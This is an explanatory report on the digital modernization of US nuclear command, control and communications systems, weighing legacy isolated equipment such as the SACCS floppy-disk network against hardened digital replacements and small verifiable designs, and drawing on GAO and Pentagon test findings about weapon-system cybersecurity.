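# Digital modernization of nuclear command systems and their exposure to AI-found software flaws

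## What a nuclear command system consists of, and what is being replaced

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, people, computers and links that warn a government of attack and carry its leader's orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, it connects the president to the three parts of the arsenal, or triad: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, ballistic missile submarines, and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on NC3 (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The armed services added them piece by piece from the 1950s on, and the last big upgrade came in the 1980s, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026).

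The United States and other nuclear-armed states are now replacing much of this equipment. Some of the old hardware is analog and cut off from outside networks. The new systems are digital and networked, with more commercial parts and far more software. Meanwhile, AI models have become able to find large numbers of software flaws, including some that human reviewers missed for decades. It is an open question whether the replacements will leave nuclear forces better protected or more exposed, and secrecy makes it harder to answer. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) points out that even the Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified.

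### From a warning to a launch

If another country fired ICBMs at the United States, the president and the military would have perhaps 15 to 30 minutes before the warheads arrived, and much less for missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast.

Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of missile engines within minutes of liftoff. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then pick up the missiles in mid-flight and track them. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the data, drawing on two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice known as dual phenomenology. False alarms help explain this practice. In 1979 a training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet attack at the North American air defense command, and in 1980 a faulty computer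 chip produced another. Both times US nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert.

If the warning holds up, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon sets up a series of secure conference calls that bring in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command in Omaha that runs nuclear operations. Officials assess the sensor data in the early calls. In a later one, the missile attack conference, they confirm the launch and coordinate a response. If the ground centers are lost, the president can take part from an E-4B, a Boeing 747 the Air Force fitted out as a flying command post.

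Only the president can order a launch. A military aide who stays nearby carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans, authentication codes and communications gear. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and picks an option.

The Pentagon center and STRATCOM then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once:

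- ultra-high-frequency radio;
- the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which resist jamming and feed special terminals at command posts;
- very-low-frequency radio from the E-6B, a converted Boeing 707 that trails a long wire antenna. These signals penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive them without surfacing.

In a missile field, the message reaches two officers in an underground launch control center. They check it against sealed authenticators, which are time-limited codes they already hold. Neither officer can act alone. Most US nuclear weapons also carry a permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents arming without the right code. Hays found no unclassified details of the modern versions of these locks. If the launch centers are destroyed, a crew aboard the E-6B can send launch commands to the silos through its Airborne Launch Control System.

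### Five functions and two demands

The Pentagon divides this work into five functions, which Cortino and Murphy take from its *Nuclear Matters Handbook*. *Situation monitoring* covers the satellites and radars, intelligence, and reports from commanders. *Planning* produces the options in the briefcase and revises them as events change. *Decision-making* takes place on the conference calls. *Force direction* means carrying out an order to launch, to stop or to disable weapons. *Force management* is the everyday work of assigning and training crews, deploying forces, and maintaining the equipment. It gets the least attention of the five, but technicians, spare parts and software updates reach the weapons through it.

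General Anthony Cotton, a former STRATCOM commander quoted in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), said the system's purpose is to make sure the people in charge know when to shoot, whether the order is authentic, and when to stop.

All five functions must meet the "always/never" requirement. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after an attack has destroyed part of the network, and must never launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Specialists call the first half positive control and the second negative control. Strengthening one can weaken the other. An extra lock on a weapon makes unauthorized use less likely, but it could also fail and block an authorized launch. Extra radio links and backup command posts make a genuine order more likely to get through, but each also gives an intruder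 another possible way in. Any change to NC3, whether it uses old or new technology, has to satisfy both halves of the requirement.

### The vocabulary of computer security

An imaginary message terminal in a launch control center can illustrate most of the terms. It receives orders over a military network, prints them for the crew, and gets software updates from a technician's laptop.

The terminal's *attack surface* is every point where someone could put in data or code, take data out, or stop the terminal working, including the network cable, the laptop port, and the supplier's own programmers. If the terminal's program mishandles messages longer than its designers expected, that flaw is a *vulnerability*, because someone could use it to make the terminal do what its owner does not intend. An *exploit* is a working method of doing so, such as a message that reliably shuts the terminal down.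 Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate steps, so a count of flaws is not a count of usable attacks. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as neither the Air Force nor the supplier knows about it. A *patch* fixes the flaw, in this case by changing the program to reject overlong messages. A patch can go onto an office computer overnight, but engineers must test and certify it before it is used on a nuclear system.

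If the military network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, the terminal is behind an *air gap*. The technician's laptop crosses that gap at every update. The laptop may well be *commercial off-the-shelf* (COTS) equipment, bought by the Air Force on the general market rather than built for the weapon.

A 1970s terminal whose maker stopped producing its chips long ago would be a *legacy system*. The best-known real example is a messaging system that ran for decades on eight-inch floppy disks. *Obscurity* protects such a machine to the extent that attackers have never seen its manual or code. *Hardening* works even if they have, for example by making the terminal reject any message that lacks a valid cryptographic signature. "Hardened" also has an older meaning in nuclear matters, which causes some confusion. It describes a silo, cable or satellite that can withstand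 blast, radiation or electromagnetic pulse. A cable hardened in this sense can still carry data to a computer with many software flaws.

Security engineers also want the information itself to have three properties, all of which Hays lists among the requirements for NC3. *Confidentiality* means that outsiders cannot read the information, which matters for war plans and codes. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered it and no fault has garbled it. *Availability* means that people can get it when they need it.

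An attacker would not need to break any codes to delay a genuine launch order. Forging one, a failure of integrity, would mean getting past the encryption, the sealed authenticators, two officers and, in most cases, the lock on the weapon. With half an hour between detection and impact, an order that arrives 40 minutes late may reach a silo that has already been destroyed. A corrupted order has much the same effect, because it fails authentication and the crew correctly ignores it. This meets the "never" requirement but not the "always" one. Losing a recall message is just as serious. Bombers can turn back, but without the message they could carry out an attack that the president had called off.

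Warning data are more exposed than launch orders in one respect, because authenticating an order shows that it came from the president but not that the president had a true picture of the attack. In 1979, a training tape set alert procedures in motion without any intruder or forged order.

### What the United States is replacing, as of late 2026

The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernizing NC3 alone to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. The program will change how the system works as well as replace worn parts. Brandon Parker, a STRATCOM general, said in September 2025 that the new NC3 would have built-in cybersecurity, connect with existing and future systems, and use automation and AI to help operators (Vergun 2025, *War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization*). Cortino and Murphy describe communications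 that increasingly rely on "internet-like networks", and doubt that all of them have been shown to work in the conditions of a nuclear war.

The systems being replaced vary widely in age. In September 2026, the Space Force retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites, a type that first flew in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). SBIRS, which took over their job, dates from 2011 and is also due for replacement. By 2025, the first launch of its successor had already slipped to 2026 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*). In space, newer digital equipment is replacing older digital equipment. The technological gap is much wider in the missile fields, where the Minuteman III has been in service since 1970.

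Its replacement, the Sentinel, is the most troubled of the programs. In early 2024 its costs passed the limits in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress and review the program when that happens. The Pentagon let the program continue but withdrew its cost and schedule baselines and its Milestone B approval, the formal go-ahead for full development, according to *National Security Snapshot* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials blame the rising costs on construction, not the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many too old or too expensive to upgrade, and now plans to build 450 new ones. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that up to 120 of them may be built on land the Air Force does not yet own.

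Work on Sentinel continues nonetheless. The program stacked a complete but inert missile in September 2026 and expects a first flight test in 2027, according to Stassis (2026) in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. The Air Force has begun dismantling parts of the Minuteman system at one base, according to Tolman (2026) in *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren*. Public sources disagree on timing. Cortino and Murphy say the first Sentinels will replace Minutemen in 2029. The U.S. Air Force's own plan, *Delivering deterrence*, promises a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026 and a first capability in the early 2030s. The Air Force's schedule seems the safer guide after the restructuring.

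The launch control centers will change along with the missile. Two-officer crews will still keep watch around the clock, but new fiber-optic cables will connect the centers to the silos, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's fact sheet *LGM-35A Sentinel*.

| Equipment | In service now | Replacement | Latest public status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning satellites | SBIRS, from 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR: four satellites in high equatorial orbit, two in polar orbit | Not yet in service in October 2026; polar launches due in 2028 | Albon; Cortino and Murphy |
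| Protected communications satellites | AEHF, first launched in 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Contract for the first two satellites in July 2025; service planned for the 2030s | Hays |
| Satellite terminals at command posts | Earlier terminals | Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals | Almost fully fielded in February 2024 | Congressional Research Service |
| Flying command post for the president | E-4B, a 1970s airframe | E-4C | Contract in April 2024; operational in the mid to late 2030s | Congressional Research Service; Cortino and Murphy |
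| Radio relay to submarines | E-6B, delivered from 1989 | E-130J | Expected in the late 2020s; upgrades keep the E-6B flying until 2038 | Cortino and Murphy; Congressional Research Service |
| Airborne command post for launching ICBMs | E-6B | "Looking Glass-Next" | Air Force announced a first meeting with industry in December 2025 | Congressional Research Service |
| Launch control centers | Minuteman centers | Sentinel centers on fiber-optic cable | Tied to the missile's schedule | Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center |
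| ICBM | Minuteman III, from 1970 | Sentinel | Restructuring; first capability in the early 2030s | U.S. Air Force |
| Stealth bomber | B-2 | B-21 | In development in May 2026, with a target of 2027; the older B-52 stays until 2050 | Cortino and Murphy |
| Missile submarine | 14 Ohio class | 12 Columbia class | Under construction in May 2026, with a target of 2030 | Cortino and Murphy |

The target years for the B-21 and the Columbia class are best read as the start of a changeover, since no navy replaces fourteen submarines in a single year. Target dates overall run from 2027 to the late 2030s, and several have already slipped. Old and new equipment will have to work together for a decade or longer, and Hays sees rising risk where the two connect. He argues that analog designs shut out some modern kinds of attack, but that connecting them to newer digital components opens the way to malicious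 software, false signals and deliberate overload.

### Four views on what to do

Some argue for keeping the old equipment wherever technicians can still maintain it, because its isolation and unfamiliar technology give attackers few ways in. Others want digital replacements that are hardened from the start, since aging hardware fails on its own and its flaws become harder to fix. A third group proposes building much smaller systems so that people can check all of their software, ideally by formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Still others argue that nobody can certify any such system, old or new, against unknown flaws, and that governments should therefore depend on these systems less, especially for decisions a president must make within minutes.

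## The case for keeping the old equipment

In April 2014, *60 Minutes* filmed a launch control center in Wyoming where one of the computers that would receive a launch order ran on eight-inch floppy disks. Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded all 450 U.S. ICBMs, told the program that the older systems provided "huge safety" on some cyber issues (CBS News, *Who's minding the nukes?*, 2014). He said engineers had analyzed the whole network a few years earlier and found it extremely secure, adding, "We're not up on the Internet." When asked, he said the engineers had recommended keeping it that way "for right now."

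Weinstein may have meant Red Domino, a review of the land-based missiles' cyber defenses that President Obama ordered in 2010. Its conclusions were still classified when Borja (2020) examined the missile force's computer security in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, so outsiders cannot check Weinstein's account. Borja found other generals arguing in public that the arsenal's age protects it.

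The phrase "for right now" matters because the officials who defended the old equipment were also planning to replace it, and none seems to have wanted to keep it forever. The strongest version of their view is that the Air Force should leave working, isolated equipment alone until engineers have shown that the replacement is harder to attack. A weaker version is that the Air Force should keep some of the old equipment only as a backup.

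The Pentagon's experience with newer systems supports keeping the old equipment. In 2018, GAO warned that automation and connectivity make weapons more vulnerable. Testers were routinely finding mission-critical flaws in weapons under development, while program officials believed their systems were secure. *FY19 Cybersecurity* (2019), a report from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees such testing, blamed the "relentless expansion" of internet-style networks for creating a boundary that the department had limited ability to defend. New vulnerabilities were appearing faster than the department could patch them, and attackers could weaponize most of them within 30 days.

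New equipment can also fail without an attacker. In 2015 tests of new satellite terminals for command posts, some nuclear emergency messages never arrived and others arrived corrupted, as Borja recounts. Crews have had decades to find such faults in the old equipment.

### The messaging system with the floppy disks

The disks shown on television belonged to the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), one of several overlapping networks that carry Emergency Action Messages from command centers to the forces. The program began in 1963 and the network became fully operational in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*.

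GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), an audit of old computers across the government, gives the most detailed public description of SACCS. The system had 175 users at missile, bomber, tanker and other units. It ran on the IBM Series/1, a computer that IBM introduced in 1976, so the Air Force must have replaced the original hardware at least once. Its programs were in assembly language, in which a programmer writes out the processor's individual instructions. Such programs run fast and need little memory, but they are hard to write and typically work on only one make of computer. Each floppy disk held 80 kilobytes, and GAO calculated that one modern flash drive could hold the contents of more than 3.2 million of them.

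GAO criticized the equipment as obsolete. Defense officials told the auditors that it was at the end of its useful life and that replacement parts were hard to find. A Pentagon spokeswoman replied that the system remained in use "because, in short, it still works", according to NHPR's *U.S. Nuclear System Relies On Outdated Technology Such As Floppy Disks* (2016). The Pentagon planned to swap the floppy disks for memory cards by the end of 2017 and to finish a $60 million replacement of the whole system in fiscal year 2020.

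The disks lasted until June 2019, when the Air Force moved SACCS to what it called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution". Valerie Insinna of the trade publication C4ISRNET broke the news that October in an article reprinted in an Air Force research center's newsletter, USAF CSDS's *News and Analysis Issue 1389* (2019). Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained the system, told her that "it's the age that provides that security" and added, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number computers use to find one another on the internet and on private networks built the same way. Rossi and a colleague would not discuss the full replacement, which the Air Force was still seeking.

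SACCS was still changing when Rossi praised its age. Young Air Force programmers constantly updated its software, mostly the parts that launch crews and other users see, and rewrote old code to make it easier to maintain. Rossi also acknowledged recent enhancements for "speed or connectivity" but did not say what they were.

### Five arguments that usually travel together

Critics sometimes call this position "security through obsolescence". It combines at least five claims: the system has no network path to the outside, its hardware is rare, it contains little code, its removable disks are too small to carry much, and people have watched it run for decades. A system can lose one of these advantages and keep the others.

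The lack of a network path, or air gap, is the most persuasive of the five because it shuts out anyone working over the internet. But SACCS is still a network, even without an IP address, and orders, software updates and repaired parts all enter it. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* report for fiscal year 2018 recommended cyber tests for every system that exchanges data "by direct, wireless, or removable means". The testing office was also improving its tools for testing systems that do not use the internet protocol. Attackers have crossed air gaps before, including the one around the Pentagon's classified networks.

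The same DOT&E report contains the most damaging public evidence against relying on age for protection. In preliminary assessments of several decades-old systems and networks "widely believed to be safe" from modern attacks, testers found technology updates that were not in the original design or security plan and could give an attacker a way in. DOT&E did not say that any of these systems were nuclear, and it described possible routes, not successful break-ins. It assessed nuclear command systems separately and classified the results. A year later, it reported that the Pentagon's top leaders had been briefed on its nuclear command assessments and that attention to the subject had increased significantly. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the findings were probably not entirely reassuring.

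What the testers found could easily happen in a missile field too. Officers may believe a system is isolated because its designers isolated it, even though technicians have been adding to it for decades. By 2019, SACCS had new storage, new software and some improvement in speed or connectivity. The Air Force may well have reviewed the security of each change, but it has not published any such review. If a connection does exist, an intruder may find few defenses beyond it. Borja cites software security experts who warn that hackers can get into older networks fairly easily through newer devices attached to them, because the networks' designers did not plan for current threats.

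Small removable disks also help isolate a system by limiting what anyone can carry across the gap. Borja grants that floppy disks have some advantages. They are hard to buy, they leave malicious code little room to hide among other files, and computers do not run programs from them automatically, as they may with a CD or USB drive. But criminals were already distributing ransomware on floppy disks in 1989. Borja also cites a 2011 analysis by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which found that most malware since the 1980s had been about 125 lines long. At 80 characters a line, that is 10 kilobytes of text, an eighth of what one SACCS disk could hold. Those programs targeted ordinary computers, so an attacker would have had to write something new for a Series/1, but the disk would have had room for it. SACCS lost whatever protection its disks gave when the Air Force retired them.

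The hardware's rarity offers a different kind of protection, which depends on what attackers know. After the CBS broadcast, the technology site Motherboard cited an Ars Technica writer's point that few hackers have experience breaking into computers from the 1960s. This probably keeps amateurs out, but it is less likely to stop a foreign intelligence service, which could buy an old machine and hire retired engineers. IBM sold the Series/1 commercially, so only the Air Force's programs and the way it connected the machines were ever secret. AI models that can analyze old code may weaken this protection further.

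Old equipment is not always obscure. According to GAO, the Defense Department and four other agencies listed Microsoft operating systems from the 1980s and 1990s in their security reports for 2014, more than a decade after the company had stopped supporting them. Such software has the drawbacks of age, and because many people know how it works, it isn't protected by being rare.

Isolation and obscurity fail in different ways. Isolation fails at a particular place, when someone adds a cable or plugs in an infected laptop. The owner can look for the connection, remove it and clean the machine. Obscurity fails when a manual, a copy of the code or a knowledgeable employee reaches an adversary. Every machine of that type then loses the protection at once, and only changing the design can restore it. The owner may never find out, because inspectors can check whether a system is isolated but not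 what a foreign government knows about it. The two protections also support each other, since an attacker who cannot reach a machine will find it harder to study it or test an exploit on it.

One argument for keeping the old equipment is that it probably runs little code. A short program has fewer places for flaws, and a small team could read all of it. Engineers estimate how many faults remain in a system from measures such as its length and complexity, as Borja notes. SACCS's programs were presumably small by modern standards, since its computer loaded 80-kilobyte disks, although the Air Force has not published the size of the code. However, assembly language lacks the automatic checks that some newer languages use to stop a program from writing outside its own memory, and few people can still read it well. A new system could have the same advantage if its programs were kept short.

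The old equipment's decades of observed behavior are good evidence about faults that occur on their own, such as worn parts and common operator errors. They are much weaker evidence about security, because an attacker looks for conditions that normal operation never produces. A flaw in how a terminal handles a malformed message could go unnoticed for 50 years if nobody ever sent one. New software has no such record, even when it runs on a machine that has one.

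The Air Force's long experience with the old equipment has not always led it to fix known problems in time. On October 23, 2010, all five launch control centers of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base lost contact with their 50 missiles for just under an hour. One analysis traced the problem to a circuit card that was out of place in one center's computer. A different loose card in the same type of computer had caused similar trouble in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations from that case, according to its own report on the 2010 failure. The Air Force spent more than $10 million on fixes in 2011. Weinstein told CBS that the episode was serious but not dangerous.

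### Parts nobody makes and skills few people have

Borja cites General John Hyten, among other officers, for the claim that the equipment's age makes it secure. But as head of STRATCOM, Hyten told Congress that nuclear command and control was "my biggest concern", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*. He called the system "robust, resilient, and ancient" and very hard to rebuild.

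Finding parts is a harder problem than covering running costs. SACCS received $5.6 million in fiscal year 2016, or about $32,000 per user, a tiny share of what the Pentagon spends on NC3. Colonel Carl Jones, who showed the CBS crew around the Wyoming launch center, said that many things in it "aren't manufactured anymore". The Air Force had to work out how to make substitutes and then test them. A broken part had left the heavy outer door that protects the corridor to the capsule stuck open for years, held in place by a crowbar. Launch crews complained that they could not always hear each other on the base's analog telephones or dial out, though launch orders travel by other, more secure systems. Budget text reposted by HigherGov, a government contracting site, lists SACCS among the systems that get money for spares and for dealing with "Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages".

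A substitute part can also weaken the security case for keeping old equipment. Someone has to design, make and test the part, and it may contain newer electronics than the one it replaces. After enough repairs, an old system can contain much new technology without having had the security review a new system would get.

Skilled people are even scarcer. Technicians replace a failed circuit board on newer equipment, but on SACCS they repair it, which can mean spending hours at a microscope to replace a single copper wire. Rossi told Insinna that some of his staff had memorized the circuits and could diagnose a part from its fault code. "That level of expertise is very hard to replace," he said. Most of the uniformed technicians had trained on modern networks and had to learn to solder. The Air Force hired civilians for the repairs because airmen would have needed years to become competent, and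 some of those civilians had been doing the work for more than a decade.

GAO found the same problem elsewhere in government. The Social Security Administration, for example, had rehired retirees to maintain its programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960. On a nuclear system, losing such people is a security problem as well as a staffing one, because when researchers discover a flaw, someone has to judge whether it affects the system and whether a patch would break anything else. Borja adds that it may be unclear how to assess old equipment against standards written after the military installed it.

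This weakens the obscurity argument in particular, because a hostile government needs only a few people who understand the old machines, and only for as long as an operation lasts, while the Air Force needs enough of them to keep the system running every day until it is retired.

TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that the Minuteman III could stay in service until it is 66 years old, or perhaps 80. Its maintenance data are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface to help manage them. Even keeping the old missile would therefore involve adding new software around it, though this software would handle maintenance records rather than launch controls.

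## The case for replacing it with hardened digital systems

The Air Force no longer treats keeping the old equipment as a long-term option. The choice now is between modernizing it promptly and "facing capability shortfalls", according to Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who handles nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, was addressing a House subcommittee. He counted more than 150 NC3 systems and said the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, manages about three-quarters of them. (The estimate of 250 that the Congressional Research Service cites presumably rests on a different way of counting.)

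STRATCOM, which became the single operational commander for NC3 after a Pentagon review in 2018, also wants to modernize. Its head, Admiral Richard Correll, called modernization a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort and said that new technologies and a more complex threat made decisions about it more urgent (Salem, *STRATCOM*, 2026).

General Thomas Bussiere made the technical argument while he led Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the land-based missiles and the bombers. He said a "digital backbone" would make the Air Force better able to upgrade its equipment and use it for several missions. The phrase roughly means a shared network and set of computers that engineers can change through software instead of rebuilding each radio or terminal. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* also quoted him as calling the cyber threat "probably the largest concern".

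The argument for replacement rests largely on what happens after an intruder gets in. An isolated terminal from the 1970s probably keeps no detailed record of the messages it handles, so its owner has little chance of noticing an attack. If its encryption method is built into the circuits and becomes unsafe, the Air Force has to replace hardware in every unit. Shortages of parts and skilled people slow any other fix. A modern terminal can log its own activity, switch to a new encryption method through a software change, and use parts still in production.

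General Stephen Davis, who leads Global Strike Command, told the Senate in April 2026 that the command is fielding a very-low-frequency receiver that works with new cryptographic standards (Davis 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). It is also using machine learning to detect intrusions and attempts to overload its networks, and developing a digital communications network that does not depend on satellites. Davis promised that security would start at the design stage.

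His case for urgency is less clear. He listed 410 "age-out risks" that could affect the Minuteman III's availability, but also reported that 98 percent of the missiles were mission-capable. A 60-day Pentagon study found that the missile could remain a viable deterrent with targeted enhancements. This evidence covers the whole weapon, not just its command equipment, and it supports replacing the missile eventually more than replacing it quickly.

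MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, argues that NC3 has to adapt because threats now develop faster. It led a team that developed a new very-low-frequency waveform, the pattern a radio uses to encode its signal, and made it work on existing receivers. According to Freeman, in *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Urgently Needed to Advance Capabilities*, this could save $200 million and let the Air Force field the improvement three to four years sooner than planned. The project shows the value of equipment that engineers can change through software, but it also complicates the choice between old and new equipment, because some of the old receivers could evidently be changed this way already.

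Hays supports modernization more cautiously. He expects digital systems to be faster and more resilient, but also to bring "unprecedented vulnerabilities". He thinks these systems need strong defenses across every part of NC3, including the supply chain, against problems that analog equipment did not have or had in a different form.

### How each defense would handle a malformed message

Suppose the imaginary message terminal described earlier is built for messages of at most 200 characters. An attacker sends a message of 2,000, and the program copies all of it into a space in memory that holds 200. The extra characters overwrite whatever the terminal had stored next to that space. The terminal may crash or, in the worst case, run the attacker's instructions.

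Strong authentication is the first obstacle to an attacker. Older networks tend to trust any device already inside them. Under *zero trust*, every user and device must prove its identity with each request, usually with a cryptographic key, and gets only the access its job requires. The terminal therefore refuses a message from a technician's infected laptop, which has no authority to send orders, but accepts one from a command-post computer that an intruder controls, because the credentials are genuine. The terminal also has to run some code to read a message's credentials, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in that code before the check is complete.

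*Network segmentation* divides a network into zones and allows only specified traffic between them. It would stop the message if the attacker had broken into, say, the base's maintenance network. The retailer Target lacked this protection in 2013, as GAO recounts in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Hackers came in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor, reached the payment system because it shared a network with other systems, and stole the data of 41 million customers. Segmentation can't block the route that genuine orders take, because the terminal has to receive them. If an attack by that route succeeds, segmentation may still keep the intruder from reaching other terminals.

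With *signed code*, the supplier uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each program, and the terminal installs or starts only programs with valid signatures. The overlong message gets past this check because the check covers only programs, and the message is data. Signing helps afterwards, when the attacker tries to install altered software that would survive a restart. It doesn't protect against flaws in the supplier's own program, because a flawed program from the supplier still has a valid signature.

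A *memory-safe language*, such as Rust, has automatic checks that assembly language lacks, and these would prevent the terminal from writing the 1,800 extra characters into neighboring memory. The terminal might still shut down when a check fails. An attacker could then keep it out of action by sending the message repeatedly, which might delay a launch order. The language also gives little protection against logic errors. If the programmers forgot to check the date on a message, the terminal could accept an old order as a new one, though the crew's sealed authenticators should expose it. Formal verification can rule out some of these errors.

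*Intrusion monitoring* compares network activity with known attacks or with normal behavior. It should set off an alarm if a message is ten times the usual maximum length or a terminal restarts for no obvious reason. However, someone has to notice the alarm, work out what it means and respond, and during a missile attack the crew might have only minutes.

*Replaceable modules* let engineers swap out the part of the program that reads messages, or the circuit board it runs on, without redesigning the rest. They would not stop the message, and a new module, like a patch, would still need testing and certification. The satellites due to replace AEHF will have a modular design of this sort, according to Hays.

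An attacker who already controls a genuine command-post computer could therefore get this message past authentication, segmentation and code signing. Whether the terminal withstands it depends mostly on how carefully the programmers wrote the code that reads messages.

### What testers found in new weapons

Outsiders cannot yet test the Air Force's promises about future equipment, but they can look at how earlier digital weapons performed. For its 2018 review, GAO read reports of cyber tests that the Pentagon ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. It also interviewed test organizations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine major programs. Those programs were too few and too selectively chosen to represent all weapons. For security reasons, GAO did not name the weapons, so readers cannot tell whether any were nuclear.

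Testers found the mission-critical flaws mentioned earlier in nearly every major program that underwent operational testing in those years. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, which testers looked up on the internet.

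Some of these weapons already had defenses like those the Air Force now promises. One system limited users' access by role, but it did not encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Another had software that correctly detected the testers, but its warning was always "red", so operators had stopped paying attention. When testers rebooted a third system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Several systems logged the testers' activity, but nobody looked at the logs. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing.

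Known flaws could also go unfixed. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same ones to take control of the system again. Program officials said they had worked out a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

The test results may overstate the danger to weapons in service, since programs can fix flaws before fielding a weapon. Some program officials also complained that testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. NSA officials and the test organizations rejected that complaint because a foreign government could spend months or years on a target, while one test team had only 41 hours. The testers mostly used simple or moderately advanced techniques.

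The tests also generally excluded industrial control systems and devices that do not connect to the internet, which limits the comparison with old nuclear equipment. They showed that new weapons were easy to break into, but not that a 1970s message terminal would have done any better if the same team had direct access to it.

### Bad practice or bad design?

Supporters of digital replacement can reply that these were failures of practice, since digital technology does not force anyone to keep a default password or ignore a log. GAO's findings give this reply a good deal of support. Until around 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its networks and office systems and paid little attention to the security of weapons. Many programs began with no high-level cybersecurity requirements, and some then tried to avoid cyber tests for that reason. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had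 "an entire generation of systems" whose designers had not adequately considered security, and that adding it late is harder and more expensive than designing it in. One system in the review did keep out remote attackers, but not people with physical access.

This is convincing about the passwords but less reassuring about the next 50 years, because a hardened system stays secure only if programmers, contractors, administrators and operators all keep doing their jobs properly. Old equipment also depends on good habits, mainly not connecting the wrong thing to it, but there are fewer to keep up. Like Hays, GAO saw a danger in connecting old and new equipment, because a weak older system can put a secure new one at risk.

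The Pentagon has tightened its rules on weapons security, issuing or updating at least 15 policies and guidance documents between 2014 and 2018. Since 2015, its survivability requirement for weapons has included operating in a "degraded cyber environment", which means continuing to work during an attack, perhaps with reduced capabilities. Under a 2017 guide, each program assigns itself a risk category based on its mission, its dependence on computers, the likely attackers and the consequences of a breach, and chooses defenses to match. Congress also told the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019.

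Evidence that the rules have worked is harder to find. In 2018, GAO said it was too early to tell, since the new requirements applied mainly to new programs that would take years to reach testing. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, a GAO briefing from the following May (Chitikila, 2019), still listed culture, workforce, basic security and frequent testing as challenges for the Pentagon. In March 2021, GAO reported that officials described more cyber testing, better access to experts and fuller guidance, but that three of the five programs whose contracts it examined had awarded them without any cybersecurity requirements. Contractors build what the contract specifies, so those programs were again leaving security until later.

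Nuclear command systems face additional requirements, most of them secret. A 2017 law requires the heads of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to jointly assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year. Systems such as the AEHF satellites must also pass nuclear certification, which Hays describes as a formal process to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended and adds no ambiguity, error or vulnerability to the chain of command. This standard is much higher than any met by the unnamed weapons GAO reviewed, but outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies it to software.

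Certification also conflicts with the main attraction of a digital backbone, that engineers can change it easily. The traditional process suits a closed system that the Pentagon can examine from end to end. Hays says designs that spread the work over many military and commercial systems are arriving faster than answers about how to certify them. Sentinel will raise a similar problem, because the Air Force plans to field a fully certified first version and add capabilities later, according to Davis. Repeating the whole process for every change would sacrifice much of the speed that Bussiere wanted, but skipping parts of it could let a flaw into a system that has already been certified.

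## The case for much smaller systems that can be verified

A system with far less software would be easier to certify, both initially and after each change. In *Security at Extreme Scales*, Eric Grosse (2019) proposed building the most critical parts of nuclear command this way. He knew the opposite approach well from his time as Google's vice president for security and privacy engineering. He wrote that two billion lines of code ran Gmail and related products. Apart from attacks that tricked users out of their passwords, he knew of almost no data theft from that infrastructure. He credited this to reviewers and friendly attackers who constantly looked for flaws, engineers who rushed to repair them, and a good deal of luck.

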